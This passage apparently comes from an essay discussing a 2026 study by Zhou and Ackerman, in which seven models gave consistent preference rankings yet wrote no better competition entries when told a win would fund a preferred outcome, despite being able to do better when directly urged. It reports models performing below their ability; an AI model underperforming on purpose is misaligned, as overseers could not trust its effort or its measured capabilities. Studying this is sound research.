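We could instead ask a model which of two things it would rather know. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, give a reason not to rely on its answer. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking based on some of them predicted 94% of the rest.

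Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the test and low in the other. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

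The models could have done better work, since their responses to a prompt with a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against their responses to the same prompt without it. They may have doubted that any sponsor existed. But they did somewhat worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring the promise.

The experiment did not test whether a model would work harder to find something out, because none of the promised outcomes was a piece of information. An experimenter could test this by giving a model a puzzle it can't solve and promising to reveal the answer if it wins the competition.
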